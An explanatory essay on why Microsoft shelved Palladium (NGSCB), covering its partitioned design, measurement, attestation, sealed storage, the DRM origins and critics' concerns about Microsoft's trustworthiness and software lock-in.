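# Why Microsoft shelved Palladium, the Next-Generation Secure Computing Base

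## What Microsoft announced in 2002 and where it came from

Palladium was a Microsoft project to build a protected partition into Windows PCs, using new hardware in the processor, the chipset, the graphics card and the keyboard connection. Programs inside the partition could keep data secret from everything else on the machine, including Windows, and could prove to a remote computer which code was running. Microsoft renamed the project the Next-Generation Secure Computing Base (NGSCB) in January 2003 and planned to ship it in Longhorn, the version of Windows released as Vista. By April 2005 the company had postponed most of it, leaving Vista with a check of the startup code tied to disk encryption.

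The public first heard of Palladium in June 2002, when Newsweek published an article about it. *The Big Secret* (Levy, 2002) listed the uses described by the engineers building it. Palladium would tell users whom they were dealing with, protect their files from thieves, stop viruses and worms, block spam, and release personal details only to parties the user had approved. It would also let people control information after sending it. A sender could prevent an e-mail from being forwarded, or write a Word document that nobody could open after a week. Intel and AMD had agreed to make the chips, and the next major Windows release, due around 2004, might include the software. Will Poole, a Microsoft vice president, told Levy that the company would have to ship 100 million of these machines before Palladium made a difference.

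Microsoft withdrew its promises about viruses and spam after about a year. Asked in a July 2003 technical FAQ whether NGSCB would stop either one, Microsoft (2003) answered "No" and blamed "some hype in the media". Ordinary Windows, along with any virus in it, would run as before beside the protected partition. An antivirus program could use the partition to guard itself against tampering, which would be useful but would not put an end to viruses. On spam, the company said only that the design might help with schemes that force a sender to do some heavy computation for each message.

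Blaming the media was not quite fair. On 1 July 2002 Microsoft (2002) had published an interview in which John Manferdelli, the general manager in charge, said that Palladium would "greatly reduce the risk of many viruses and spyware". InternetNews' *Is Microsoft’s Palladium a Trojan Horse?* also traced the claim about spam to the company. But reporters did inflate the claims. Levy had written that viruses could not damage the *protected parts* of a system. Thurrott (2002) had only the Newsweek report to work from, and in *Microsoft's Secret Plan to Secure the PC* he dropped that qualifier, implying that viruses could not damage any part of the system.

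### Why an ordinary PC cannot keep a secret

If a banking program holds a password in memory, the kernel, the core of the operating system, can read it. The kernel runs in a privileged mode of the processor and controls which parts of memory each program can read, so it can read all of them. So can every driver (the code that operates a device such as a printer or graphics card) loaded into the kernel, and so can a virus that gets in among the drivers. Encrypting the password doesn't solve the problem, because the program needs a key to decrypt it, and the key has to be stored somewhere the kernel can read.

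A separate chip to hold the key does not help much by itself. England, DeTreville and Lampson point out in a Microsoft patent, *Digital rights management operating system*, that any operating system, trustworthy or not, can call on such a chip. The chip therefore needs a way to identify the software calling it. Anyone with physical access to the machine can also start a different operating system, or run the banking program under a debugger, a tool for inspecting a program as it runs. Seth Schoen, a technologist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, heard the Palladium team make this case at a briefing. According to Schoen (2002), in *Palladium summary?*, the team had concluded that software alone could not protect one part of a general-purpose system from another.

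Their remedy relies on a few older ideas. A *hash* is a short number computed from a file, and it changes completely if anything in the file changes. The Palladium design uses the hash function SHA-1, which produces 160 bits for any input. The hash of the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins 2fd4e1c6 in hexadecimal. If "dog" is changed to "cog", it begins de9f2c7f. Nobody knows a practical way to write a different program with the same SHA-1 hash as a given one, so the hash can identify the program. A *measurement* is the hash that the hardware computes of code it is loading.

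A *public and private key* are a pair of linked numbers. The owner publishes the public key and keeps the private one secret. In a toy version of RSA, the system Palladium was to use, the public key is the exponent 3, the private key is the exponent 7, and all arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by 33. To sign the number 4, the owner computes 4⁷ = 16,384, which leaves the remainder 16. Anyone can check the signature with the public key by computing 16³ = 4,096, which leaves the original 4. The private key is easy to work out when the numbers are this small, but nobody can work it out with the 2,048-bit keys that Schoen noted down. In Palladium, the private key was to stay permanently inside a *security chip*.

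The *trusted computing base* is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security claim to hold. For a banking password on an ordinary PC, it includes the whole Windows kernel and every driver, even the webcam's. Microsoft meant Palladium to shrink this base to the new hardware and a small separate kernel with a few supporting services. In 2002 the company called that kernel the "trusted operating root", and its engineers called it the "nub". Microsoft later named it the *nexus*. Programs running under it were called *agents*. Microsoft promised to publish the source code of all the software in this smaller base so that outsiders could check it.

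*Digital rights management*, or DRM, enforces a supplier's rules on a machine the supplier does not control. For example, it can stop a rented film from playing after two days, even though the file is still on the renter's disk. DRM has to guard against the customer, who also controls the kernel. England and colleagues write in their patent that the legitimate user of a computer can be an adversary of the company that supplies the content.

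Out of these pieces the team built four features:

- *Strong process isolation* walls off memory so that neither other programs nor Windows can read or alter an agent.
- *Sealed storage* encrypts data so that, by default, only the software that saved them, on the same machine, can get them back.
- The *secure path* protects what the user types on its way to an agent, and what the agent shows on its way to the screen.
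- *Attestation* gives another party a signed statement, backed by the security chip, of which code is running.

### From DVDs to a Windows feature

The project began with films. In 1997 Peter Biddle was Microsoft's liaison to the DVD industry, where the studios wanted protection against copying, and he doubted that software could provide it. According to Schoen's notes, Biddle decided that "a blob is a blob": bits are bits, and keeping a medical record private on somebody else's computer is technically the same problem as keeping a film from being copied there. Levy reports that Biddle joined up with two colleagues, Paul England and Manferdelli, and that they worked on the idea in time taken from their regular jobs. (Manferdelli put the start "about four years" before July 2002, so a little later.)

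An early form of the idea was called "Trusted Windows". Biddle and colleagues took it to Adam Barr, a Microsoft developer working on Windows 2000, as a way to stop the copying of DVDs. Butler Lampson, a senior computer scientist at the company, suggested a hypervisor, a layer of software that lets two operating systems share one machine. One would be Windows 2000, and the other a stripped-down system that only played DVDs. The later design kept this arrangement of a small trusted system beside a large untrusted one.

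England, Lampson and John DeTreville applied for two patents in 1999. The one already mentioned describes an operating system that refuses to load an untrusted program while a trusted one has protected content in memory, or clears that content first. If the user starts an operating-system-level debugger, the system gives up its trusted identity. The companion patent, *Loading and identifying a digital rights management operating system*, describes how a machine proves which operating system it is running. The machine builds an identity for the operating system from the components it has loaded, the processor signs statements with its private key, and a content provider uses those statements to decide whether to send content.

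Both patents were granted in December 2001, and Young (2001), in *MS Patent for DRM OS*, immediately sent the abstract of the first to a cryptography mailing list. Critics therefore already had it when the Newsweek article appeared six months later, and many took it for the blueprint of Palladium. DeTreville objected in a letter that Young (2002) passed on in *Microsoft censors Newsweek*. He wrote that neither he nor Lampson was a Palladium programmer and that he believed Newsweek had meant another patent, which he did not name. But England was one of the project's founders, and Lampson later listed these patents in his curriculum vitae as work on NGSCB, so they seem clearly related to Palladium. The first patent is still a poor guide to what Palladium would have done, because it describes an operating system that refuses to run some programs, which the team did not end up building.

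By 1999 the group thought their idea mattered more for security and privacy than for films. In 2000 they told engineers at Microsoft's hardware conference that privacy protection, computer security and content protection were one and the same. Bill Gates similarly told Levy that the idea started with music but that e-mail and documents were the more interesting use. AMD signed on eagerly, while Intel declined at first and later joined. Microsoft formally approved the project in October 2001 and set up a product unit for it. In April 2002 it held a first design review with about 37 companies under non-disclosure agreements.

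In 1999 Compaq, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Intel and Microsoft founded the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance (TCPA), a separate effort from Palladium, to write a common specification for security hardware in PCs. By the time of the Newsweek article, which didn't mention it, the alliance had 180 members, according to eWeek's *Microsofts Latest Security Plan*. eWeek's *Palladium Talk Riles OEMs* (2002) reported that leading PC and processor makers rejected Microsoft's suggestion that it had needed to prod the hardware makers.

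In 2002 people often confused the two projects, though EFF's *Trusted Computing* (2003) distinguished them. The alliance specified a chip, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), and a way to measure a PC's startup code stage by stage. Palladium was an operating system feature that also needed changes to the processor, chipset, graphics and input hardware, and it took a single measurement, of the nexus. It could not use the existing version of the chip, 1.1. In April 2003 a new body, the Trusted Computing Group, took over the alliance's specifications. Microsoft expected NGSCB to use the next version of the chip as its security chip.

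### Why people distrusted Microsoft

Palladium's users would have to trust Microsoft, which wrote the nexus. That was a lot to expect in 2002, because a federal appeals court had ruled the year before that the company had illegally maintained its monopoly in PC operating systems. Palladium would at first work only with Windows, and *Palladium Debate Heats Up* (Fisher, 2002) describes critics who saw it as an attempt to use security to extend that monopoly. Levy had also raised this point in the original article.

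Microsoft also had a poor reputation for security. Gates had partly acknowledged the problem in a January 2002 memo to his staff that made security a top priority. Sun Microsystems, a rival, said in a statement printed by Computerworld that it looked forward to Microsoft addressing its "immense security issues". Thurrott, who was mostly enthusiastic about Palladium, called the phrase "Microsoft security" an oxymoron of sorts.

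The shortage of technical detail made this worse. Chris Hoofnagle of the Electronic Privacy Information Center told InternetNews that Microsoft wanted to be "the gatekeeper of identity", and pointed to the two patents as a sign of where the project might go. Mario Juarez, the product manager, replied that users would decide whether to turn Palladium on, but admitted that the company did not have all the answers yet. Hoofnagle's guess was reasonable given what had been published by then, although it got the design wrong.

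### Reporting code and refusing it

Palladium was not designed to block software that Microsoft had not approved, though it was natural to conclude this from how Levy and Manferdelli described it. Levy had written that Palladium "won't run unauthorized programs", and Manferdelli that memory in these machines would run only "trusted" code. Most of the later arguments about Palladium depend on the difference between that conclusion and the actual design.

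A machine can *refuse* code by checking each piece before it runs, usually for the signature of an approved authority, and stopping if the check fails. England and colleagues describe one such arrangement, secure boot, in which a trusted program runs when the power comes on and checks the first layer of the operating system, which checks the next layer, and so on up to the applications. Someone has to decide in advance whose code will pass. In one research design they discuss, the list of acceptable operating systems or publishers had to be built into the BIOS, the firmware that starts the PC.

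A machine can also merely report code, loading whatever the user gives it, recording a measurement of it, and preventing the software from falsifying that measurement afterwards. Palladium was meant to do this. Windows or Linux would start as usual, without any check, and the user would start a nexus later, perhaps days later. The hardware would take the nexus's hash and store it in the security chip, where no software could change it. An altered nexus would load just as well as the original, but its hash would be different, so the chip would not unseal the original's data for it. A bank that asked what was running would get a true answer or, if the user preferred, no answer, and could then decline to deal with that machine.

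Replying to critics on a cryptography mailing list, Biddle (2002) wrote in *Re: dangers of TCPA/palladium* that the security model "doesn't depend on some apps being prevented from running". According to Microsoft's FAQ, the nexus and the security chip have no part in starting the operating system, so they cannot block it, its drivers, or any program that does not request their services.

Biddle openly acknowledged that reporting had a limit. A service could insist on talking to a particular program and verify that it was genuine, but it had no reliable way to tell whether some other program was also running, so it could not insist that the other program be absent.

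Adam Back, the cryptographer Biddle was answering, argued that a small configuration change might make the same hardware and firmware allow only certified operating systems to start, as Microsoft's Xbox game console already did. Biddle replied that the Xbox solved a different problem, and that the BIOS on a Palladium PC could load any operating system. He was right about the design, but that didn't guarantee that a later version would work the same way or that a legislature wouldn't require restrictions. Senator Ernest Hollings was then sponsoring a bill to require copy protection in digital devices.

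Schoen noted the critics' point that banks, film studios and other services might come to treat every nexus except Microsoft's as untrustworthy. Owners would still be free to run a different nexus, but few services would work with it.

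## The protected partition and how programs had to be split for it

Set-top boxes, game consoles and smart cards are closed machines, which keep secrets by making it hard to change their operating system or run unknown programs. In *A Trusted Open Platform* (IEEE Computer, July 2003), England, Lampson and colleagues agree that closed machines make data easier to protect but consider them too inflexible to replace the PC. Their design for Microsoft had to let people attach any peripheral and run any software without involving a central authority. Most existing peripherals had to keep working, and the new hardware could not add much to the cost of a PC.

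The team also decided against simply adding sealed storage and attestation to Windows. The team's main security goal was *assurance*, the confidence an owner can have that a system behaves correctly, especially under attack. They saw little prospect of that in a mass-market operating system, which had tens of millions of lines of code written for features and speed and relied on drivers from many companies, all of it constantly changing.

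England and colleagues proposed partitioning the machine, much as Lampson had suggested for playing DVDs, with a thin layer of software called a *machine monitor* keeping the operating systems apart. Windows would still manage most of the devices and run existing programs, and the second system would be small enough to check. They mention several candidates for this second system, including an ordinary operating system confined by the monitor and a single program running by itself. The nexus was a small kernel built for the purpose.

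### Starting the nexus

Windows loaded the nexus, but by then it might have been running for days and might already have been infected with a virus. Biddle wrote in August 2002 that Palladium treated the BIOS, the firmware and the privileged Windows code as untrusted. The launch therefore had to produce a trustworthy nexus even if an attacker already controlled the system that started it.

Windows first loads the nexus code into memory on request. A virus could alter the code at this point, but it could not hide the change, because Windows does not take the measurement that would reveal it.

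The processor and its microcode (low-level instructions built into the chip) measure the nexus, record the result and start the nexus in a fixed, known state. The security chip either takes the measurement itself or gets it from the hardware in a way that software cannot falsify. The hardware measures only the nexus, so a BIOS update or a new printer driver doesn't change the result.

The processor also blocks outside access to the memory that the nexus occupies, so Windows can no longer read or change it. Biddle explained that this protection did not encrypt the memory. The programs on the disk were not encrypted either, because encryption would not have made them more secure.

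Disks and network cards can read and write memory without going through the processor, using *direct memory access* (DMA), so blocking the processor's own access is not enough. A virus that controlled the network card's driver could make the card copy the nexus's memory and send it to another computer. The design therefore kept a list of the memory pages that these devices could not access. Peinado, England and colleagues (2004) call this list an exclusion vector in *Enforcing isolation among plural operating systems*, a Microsoft patent application. With the list in force, Windows drivers could still control their devices directly, and the trusted software needed no drivers of its own for them. This is largely how the team kept most drivers out of the trusted computing base.

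Once running, the nexus can start agents, usually at the request of a program in Windows. It gives each agent its own isolated memory and measures the agent, just as the hardware measured the nexus. *A Logical Account of NGSCB* (Abadi and Wobber, 2004) describes this arrangement in a formal logic. In simplified notation, an agent is identified as K | N | A, where K is a key of the security chip, N is the hash of the nexus, A is the hash of the agent, and the bar means "quoting". The chip attests to the nexus's statements, and the nexus attests to the agent's. If someone runs the same agent under a modified nexus, N changes, so a bank that accepts the original combination has no reason to accept the new one.

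A hash identifies some programs better than others. An interpreter runs whatever script the user gives it, so its hash reveals very little about what it will do. England and colleagues suggested hashing such a program together with its input, which would give "interpreter A, running script B" its own identity.

Only one nexus could run at a time, but it could host several agents. The nexus kept them apart with ordinary virtual memory, as Windows does with its own programs. The improvement was that a much smaller kernel did the separating, with no outside drivers loaded into it. According to Biddle, an agent could even hide its presence from everything except the nexus.

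In an interview Microsoft (2003) published on 7 May, Biddle said the team had first got a nexus running during the previous year. It could display a window and, with help from the hardware, stop one protected program from reading another's memory.

### Beside Windows or beneath it

Accounts from the time disagree about whether the nexus loaded before or after the Windows kernel. Schoen's notes from July 2002, *Palladium summary?*, describe it as a memory manager that had more privilege than the kernel and loaded before it. A month later, Biddle said it loaded after the kernel, and the 2003 design paper gives the same order.

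In May 2003, Bryan Willman, one of the architects, called Windows the "left-hand side" of the machine and the partition the "right-hand side". Microsoft's July 2003 FAQ described an environment that runs "alongside the operating system, not underneath it".

But the article by England and colleagues, published the same month, has a diagram with Windows on the left, the nexus on the right and the machine monitor underneath both. Abadi and Wobber wrote a year later that the nexus might combine a hypervisor with a trusted guest operating system, which would put part of the nexus underneath Windows too.

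The design published in mid-2003 therefore put the nexus beside Windows, as the FAQ said, but the FAQ left out the monitor. Its readers might have wanted to know about the monitor, because software underneath an operating system can control that system, and many people suspected Microsoft of wanting that kind of control. In the design paper, the monitor has the narrower job of stopping the two sides from interfering with each other.

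### What Windows still supplied

The nexus was small because it left much of the work to Windows. In October 2003 Microsoft gave developers a guide to writing agents, *Next-Generation Secure Computing Base* (Cram, 2003). According to the guide, the nexus would contain only the services that agents needed and that were critical to its integrity, such as access control and memory isolation. It relied on Windows for other standard services, such as scheduling, which decides which program uses the processor next. The nexus encrypted its data before exposing them to Windows.

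Files also reached the agent indirectly. A disk could not write into protected memory, so Windows first had to read a file into ordinary memory, and the agent then copied it across. The Microsoft patent *System for isolating first computing environment from second execution environment* (England, Peinado and Willman, 2010) covers this kind of sharing between the two systems, in which data are copied from one portion of memory to another.

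A virus in control of Windows could still do a lot of damage without reading an agent's secrets. It could prevent the nexus from loading, give an agent no processor time, or drop the agent's network traffic. England and colleagues claimed that the system would protect the confidentiality and integrity of data, but did not claim that it would protect *availability*, the assurance that a program will run and its data will be there when needed.

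Some of Microsoft's examples blurred this distinction. In the May interview, Willman imagined a drug company protecting its clinical trial results, and said NGSCB would ensure that nobody could breach or modify the files. A virus could not have read the encrypted results or changed them without the agent detecting it, but it could have deleted the files, because Windows managed the disk they were on. Similarly, the partition could help guarantee that nobody had corrupted the antivirus program in Microsoft's FAQ, but not that Windows would let it run.

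To guarantee availability, the nexus would have needed its own scheduler and its own disk and network drivers, which would have brought back much of the code that the team was trying to keep out. Giving up that guarantee seems a good choice for protecting a banking password, since a customer is much better off with a bank agent that won't start than with a stolen password. It would have been a poor choice for a burglar alarm, which has to keep running to be useful.

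Isolation also did not protect against mistakes inside the partition. England and colleagues wrote that resistance to software attacks would depend on hardware and software without security-relevant bugs. An agent that mishandled a message from Windows could still leak its secrets, and attestation would correctly identify the faulty agent without revealing the fault. Jason Brooks of eWEEK Labs similarly wrote in *NGSCB Spells Better Security for Windows* (2003) that attestation confirms what a piece of code is, but any assurance about its quality has to come from somebody else.

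Biddle expected even writing a nexus to be "really hard". His team wrote formal specifications and generated some of the source files from them, so programmers had to change the specification to change one of those files. He thought many developers would find these methods alien.

### Dividing a program

An existing Windows program would run on an NGSCB machine as before, but the partition would not protect it. Its developer couldn't simply move it into the partition, because the nexus offered only a limited set of functions and a Windows program typically depends on many others. Cram called the partition "a very restricted development environment" compared with ordinary Windows.

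Cram advised dividing the program so that most of it stayed in Windows and a small agent handled the sensitive work, such as encryption or signatures. Cram compared the partition to a fireproof safe in a house, which is a good place for important documents but not for a living room. As a rule of thumb, anything that could stay in Windows without compromising information should stay there.

A *component* agent worked with a program in Windows, while a *stand-alone* agent did everything inside the partition. Another kind of agent provided services to other agents. One of these, the Trusted User Interface Engine, drew the other agents' windows.

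The two halves of a divided program could not share memory. In an ordinary program, one part can give another a document by passing a pointer, the address in memory where the document starts. A program outside the partition could not use an address inside it, so the halves had to send each other messages through a controlled channel.

The sender first had to *flatten* the data. A word processor, for example, may store a document as thousands of separate pieces linked by pointers. To send it, the program would have to write the pieces out as a single run of bytes, which the agent would then have to interpret. Cram warned that the channel might be slower than developers would like. Every message also required some coordination between the two sides' scheduling, so a few large messages were better than many small ones.

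### Signing a document

Suppose someone writes a purchase order in a text editor and wants to sign it digitally. On an ordinary PC, malicious software could steal the signing key. It could also change the order from ten chairs to a thousand just before the user signs it, without the user seeing the change.

England and colleagues suggested using sealed storage for the key and the secure path for showing the document and getting the user's approval. Cram recommended writing most of the editor as an ordinary Windows program, with a small agent to sign what it produced. Taken together, they imply roughly this procedure:

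1. The user writes the order in the ordinary editor, which still handles typing, formatting, printing and saving.
2. The user clicks "Sign". The editor asks for the signing agent, flattens the document and sends it through the channel.
3. The agent copies the document into its protected memory and displays it in a window that Windows cannot read or alter.
4. The user reads the order again in that window and approves it with a keyboard or mouse whose signals Windows cannot fake.
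5. The agent unseals the signing key, signs the document it has just displayed, and sends the signature back.
6. The editor saves the signature with the document.

The user has to read the order twice because only the second window is reliable. A virus could change the document before step 2, but the user would see the change in the agent's window. If the virus changed the document after step 5, the signature would no longer match. The virus could also discard the signature, which would inconvenience the user but would not produce a forged order.

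The key stays inside the partition. The signature isn't secret, so it can go back to Windows without further protection. If the agent were returning a password instead, under Cram's guide it would have to protect the password before sending it.

To add this feature, the developer would have to write new code in the editor to flatten the document and exchange messages with the agent. The agent would be a separate program with its own code for obtaining the key and signing. It would also need a new user interface, even if the editor already had a "Sign" window. An agent had to describe its windows in a language based on XML, a text format for structured data, and the Trusted User Interface Engine then drew them.

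Cram's guide gives an example of such an interface, a window with the words "Hello World!" and an "Add" button. Clicking the button replaces it with an "OK" button, and clicking that one closes the window. The developer writes one piece of XML for the window, another for the second button, and a separate function for each click. This is not much work, but very little of the code could come from an existing Windows program.

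Displaying the document could be much harder. A plain-text purchase order is simple to show, but a word-processor file may have fonts, tables, footnotes and charts, and the agent would have to show all of them correctly for the user to know what the signature covered. Moving that much layout code into the agent would defeat the purpose of keeping it small, which was to make it easier to check.

One way around this is to sign a picture. Abadi and Wobber describe a banking example, which they credit to Lampson and Paul Leach, in which the customer's usual banking program runs in Windows, perhaps in a web browser. For the sensitive step, the program calls an agent, which opens an encrypted connection to the bank. The connection may run through Windows, but the encryption happens inside the agent. The bank sends an image of the transfer, and the agent displays it, perhaps with a special border.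 The customer types a password and clicks "OK", and the agent tells the bank that the customer has approved that exact image, which it can identify by its hash. The agent only has to display the image and collect the customer's answer, so it doesn't need to interpret the transfer.

Other programs would have been harder to split. Nearly everything an instant messenger does involves the private conversation, which the user types and the program has to display and encrypt before sending. Cram advised developers to write a secure messenger almost entirely inside the partition, and Microsoft supplied a sample called Secure Chat. The developer of an existing messenger could therefore have kept very little of the old code.

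Agents would also have been awkward to debug. In the 2003 preview, developers could not debug an agent with Visual Studio, Microsoft's standard programming tool, and needed a special set of tools instead. England and colleagues also intended the debuggable version of a program to have a different identity from the ordinary version, so by default it could not have unsealed the ordinary version's data. This restriction was sensible because a debugger can be used to steal secrets, but it meant that a developer could not easily investigate a problem that appeared only with a customer's real data.

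Brooks concluded that NGSCB would be only as useful as the software that supported it. He also expected NGSCB to be hard to manage, because agents would communicate with each other, with Windows and with remote services, and users would have to track which connections to trust. Many software makers did not want to rewrite their programs, which was part of the reason Microsoft changed the design in 2004.

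### Programs that did not use the nexus

Microsoft had promised that nobody would *have* to change existing software. In the May 2003 interview, Biddle said that everything that ran on a PC would also run on an NGSCB machine, "including applications, device drivers, and everything else". Two months later the FAQ said "virtually anything" and added a footnote listing some exceptions:

- Some debuggers might need an update, although they could still work.
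- Some special performance tools might need an update.
- Software that wrote directly to the alliance's security hardware would need an update.
- Hardware-level routines for scrubbing memory would need attention.
- Crash-dump software from companies other than Microsoft might need an update.
- Hibernation features run by the BIOS would need an update.

The FAQ doesn't explain why, but the likely reason for several of these is that they are designed to access all of the machine's memory. Crash-dump software saves the contents of memory after a failure so that an engineer can look for the cause. Hibernation saves them so that the computer can switch off and later resume where it stopped. On an NGSCB machine, the hardware would block both from some pages of memory. If it didn't, they would copy an agent's secrets to the disk, where any program in Windows might read them.

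The FAQ called these exceptions "esoteric", which seems fair for most of them. Few people would have noticed a change to a memory-scrubbing routine. Hibernation was more familiar, especially on laptops, but the footnote covered only the kind that the BIOS ran.

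## Sealed storage and the fear of lock-in

The partition protects an agent's memory only while the agent is running. To keep data longer, the agent has to save it on a disk that Windows controls, where a virus can copy it. If the agent encrypts the data but leaves the key on the same disk, the virus can copy both.

EFF illustrates sealed storage with a private diary. The SirCam worm had e-mailed documents from infected PCs to random strangers, and a diary could easily have been among them. Encrypting it with a short password would not have protected it, because anyone with a copy of the file can try every possible password. A virus could also replace the encryption program with a version that leaks the text. With sealed storage, neither another machine nor an altered program can decrypt the diary.

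### Seal and unseal

The security chip holds a secret key, K, that never leaves it. A program that wants to save some data, X, gives the chip the measurement, C, of the program that may read them later. Usually a program names itself. In the sample implementation that England and colleagues describe, the *seal* operation bundles X and C with the measurement of the program making the request, encrypts the bundle under K, and adds a check value that exposes any tampering:

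Seal(X, C) = Encrypt with K (X, C, measurement of the sealer)

The result can go on an ordinary disk. The *unseal* operation then works like this:

1. The chip decrypts the bundle and verifies the check value. This step fails if anyone has changed the bundle or if a different machine sealed it.
2. The chip compares C with the measurement of the program that is asking. If they differ, the program gets an error message.
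3. If they match, the program gets X and the measurement of the sealer.

A program that unseals data needs the sealer's measurement because any program can seal data for any other. A virus could seal its own encryption key for a banking agent and leave it where the agent looks for the real one. Unless the agent checked which program had sealed the key, it would encrypt the customer's data with a key that the virus also had.

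The chip provides these operations to the nexus, and the nexus provides similar ones to its agents. Suppose a word processor called Quill has an agent that seals a letter for itself, and a competing word processor is called Scribe. Four invented characters can stand in for each measurement:

| Program asking for the letter | Measurement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quill's agent | 7a3f | The letter opens |
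| Quill's agent with a virus in it | 58d4 | Error, wrong measurement |
| Scribe's agent | c210 | Error, wrong measurement |
| Quill's agent after a security patch | 1e9b | Error, wrong measurement |
| Quill's agent on another PC | 7a3f | Error, wrong chip |

Sealed storage is meant to keep data from a virus, as in the second row. But comparing hashes shows only that two pieces of code differ, not whether the new code is a virus, a competing product or a security patch, so the products and patches in the next two rows are locked out too.

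### Opening the file with a rival program

Scribe can't open the file even if the person who wrote the letter owns the PC and knows every password on it. The owner can't pass Scribe off as Quill, because the nexus measures the program itself. Microsoft conceded that a dedicated hacker could conceivably remove the chip from the motherboard and extract its key, but few people would do that to switch word processors.

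The easy way to avoid lock-in is through Quill, whose agent can open the letter. Quill could offer a command that saves an unsealed copy, or its maker could have the agent seal the letter for c210, since the seal operation accepts any program's measurement. Sealing therefore does not have to lock anyone in, but the program's maker decides whether it does.

Sealing also affects only the sealed copy. Abadi and Wobber point out that the same data may exist in some other form that other programs can read. Someone who kept an ordinary copy of the letter could still open it in another program, but a worm like SirCam could read that copy too.

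### Surviving an update

England and colleagues acknowledged that patches would cut off access to sealed data. A patch to Quill's agent would affect only Quill's files, but a patch to the nexus would lock every agent on the machine out of its secrets.

Their solution was for the old version to hand its secrets to the new one before it stopped running. They gave two ways of deciding which new version to trust. An administrator could type in its measurement. Alternatively, the old nexus could contain its maker's public key and accept any successor that the maker had signed for. Suppose the old nexus measures 40b2 and the new one 9d17:

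1. The update arrives with a signed statement that 9d17 is the successor.
2. The old nexus checks the signature with the public key it contains.
3. It unseals its secrets and seals them again for 9d17. If a single root secret protects all the others, it only has to do this once.
4. The user starts the new nexus, which measures 9d17 and can read everything.

Agents could handle their own updates in the same way or get help from the nexus.

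The industry's specification for the chip had the same problem. In *Secure Data Management in Trusted Computing*, Kühn, Kursawe and colleagues found that a security patch could make sealed data inaccessible even if the machine remained at least as secure as before. They thought the fear of losing data would be a major obstacle to large-scale use. The problem was worse for a machine that measured everything it loaded at startup, because a change to any part could lock the data. Kühn and colleagues therefore recommended measuring only a small core, as NGSCB did.

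They also proposed an "update manager" to seal the data again before each update. An outside party would certify that the new version was as secure as the old one. The process had to survive a power failure halfway through. England and colleagues do not discuss that case, but a power failure between steps 3 and 4 could make the sealed data unrecoverable if the nexus had already discarded the old copy of the root secret.

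### New machines and broken chips

The sealing key K never leaves the chip, so a sealed file can't be read on a new PC. Microsoft's FAQ said that owners would still be able to move their data, because an agent on one NGSCB machine could encrypt it for another. This operation, which Abadi and Wobber call PKSeal, encrypts the data with a public key instead of tying it to the local chip, and whoever holds the matching private key can read it. Companies already moved secret keys between cryptographic accelerators in a similar way.

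Backup relied on a chain of keys. The chip's key would normally protect an intermediate key, which in turn protected the files. If the motherboard burned out, the chip's key would be lost, but a backup copy of the intermediate key would still open a backup copy of the files. According to the FAQ, the operating system would provide this service. Biddle had similarly written in 2002 that the nexus would manage the agents' keys because this made moving data "far more manageable". Abadi and Wobber note a drawback of this arrangement: some keys sit in the machine's memory instead of staying in the chip.

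Microsoft had good reason not to leave this job to the chip. The specification included a way to move a chip's main storage key to a replacement, but Kühn and colleagues knew of no chip that implemented it. The feature was optional, worked only between chips from the same manufacturer, and needed that manufacturer's help. They warned that the manufacturer could charge high fees, and that an owner could not move the key if the manufacturer had gone out of business. The specification also included keys that owners could move between machines, but programs could not use them for sealing.

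England and colleagues preferred to let each nexus and agent set its own rules for exporting data, instead of building inflexible rules into the hardware. This is sensible engineering, since a diary and a rented film need different rules. It also means the FAQ's assurance about moving data depended on the software's developers. A developer could let users move files to the same program on a new PC but provide no way to move them to a competitor's program.

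### What it costs to leave

Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge University, became the best-known critic of this possibility. The first version of his *Trusted Computing Frequently Asked Questions*, written in 2002, said that Microsoft wanted to make switching from Office to rivals such as OpenOffice more expensive so that it could charge more for upgrades. Word could encrypt every document with keys that only Microsoft's programs could use.

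Anderson's *Cryptography and Competition Policy* explains the economics of lock-in. When customers find it hard to leave a company, their total value to it is about equal to what it would cost all of them to switch. If they were worth more, a competitor could profitably pay them to move, and if they were worth less, the company could raise its prices without losing them.

For example, suppose that a law firm with 100 employees uses Office and is considering OpenOffice, which is free, and that the two programs are equally good. Switching would cost the firm $50,000: $20,000 for retraining, $5,000 for installation, $15,000 for converting the old files, and $10,000 for dealing with later incompatibilities. Microsoft can charge the firm up to $50,000 for its future use of Office, and the firm will stay. If sealing adds another $50,000 to the cost of converting the files, Microsoft can charge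 up to $100,000, even though Office is no better. Anderson claimed more generally that if switching becomes twice as hard, the value of Microsoft's software business should double.

Converting files is cheap on an ordinary PC partly because competitors can work out each other's formats. Anderson (2003), in *‘Trusted Computing’ Frequently Asked Questions*, gave the example of Word and WordPerfect, whose makers each tried to read the other's files while making their own hard to read. European law allows such *reverse engineering* for compatibility, but Anderson pointed out that it doesn't guarantee success. A good programmer can eventually work out a format, but opening a sealed file takes a key that the programmer doesn't have.

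Small companies would also suffer. Someone with a clever idea for handling address books could write a program that read the half-dozen common formats and immediately have millions of potential customers. Anderson expected that if the formats were sealed, their owners would charge rent for access. Printer makers were already doing something similar, using chips in ink cartridges to detect other companies' cartridges. Designing such a chip was too expensive for most software companies, but NGSCB would have given all of them a way to do the same.

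Anderson's main example is a law firm whose clients send it documents with rules attached, perhaps that only certain partners may read them. After five years the firm may hold protected documents from a thousand clients and need a signed certificate from each before moving them to OpenOffice. Some of those clients will have fallen out with the firm, and others will not bother to reply. The firm may have to keep the documents for six years in case somebody sues it for malpractice, so it would have to keep running Windows and Office alongside the new system. In *‘Trusted Computing’ and Competition Policy*, a shorter version of the paper, Anderson says that only the person who created a document could override its rules.

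This example depends on attestation as well as sealing, because a client would have to check what software the firm was running before sending it anything. Sealing would then keep the document inside that software for the next six years. EFF similarly blamed attestation for lock-in and said that sealed storage could make it worse. But a program can lock in its own user's files by sealing them, without any attestation, as Quill could.

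Anderson seems right about the direction of the effect, since customers who cannot easily leave will usually pay more. The doubling is less certain because it assumes that the customers are already committed and that the rival product is about as good. Anderson acknowledged that the theory had "some ifs and buts". A firm that foresaw the problem could refuse to seal its files, or demand a discount before it started. Anderson quotes a similar argument from the economist Hal Varian, that expensive printer cartridges may do little harm if printer makers compete hard, because they will cut the price of the printer to win the sale. Varian thought that this reasoning failed in concentrated markets, such as operating systems.

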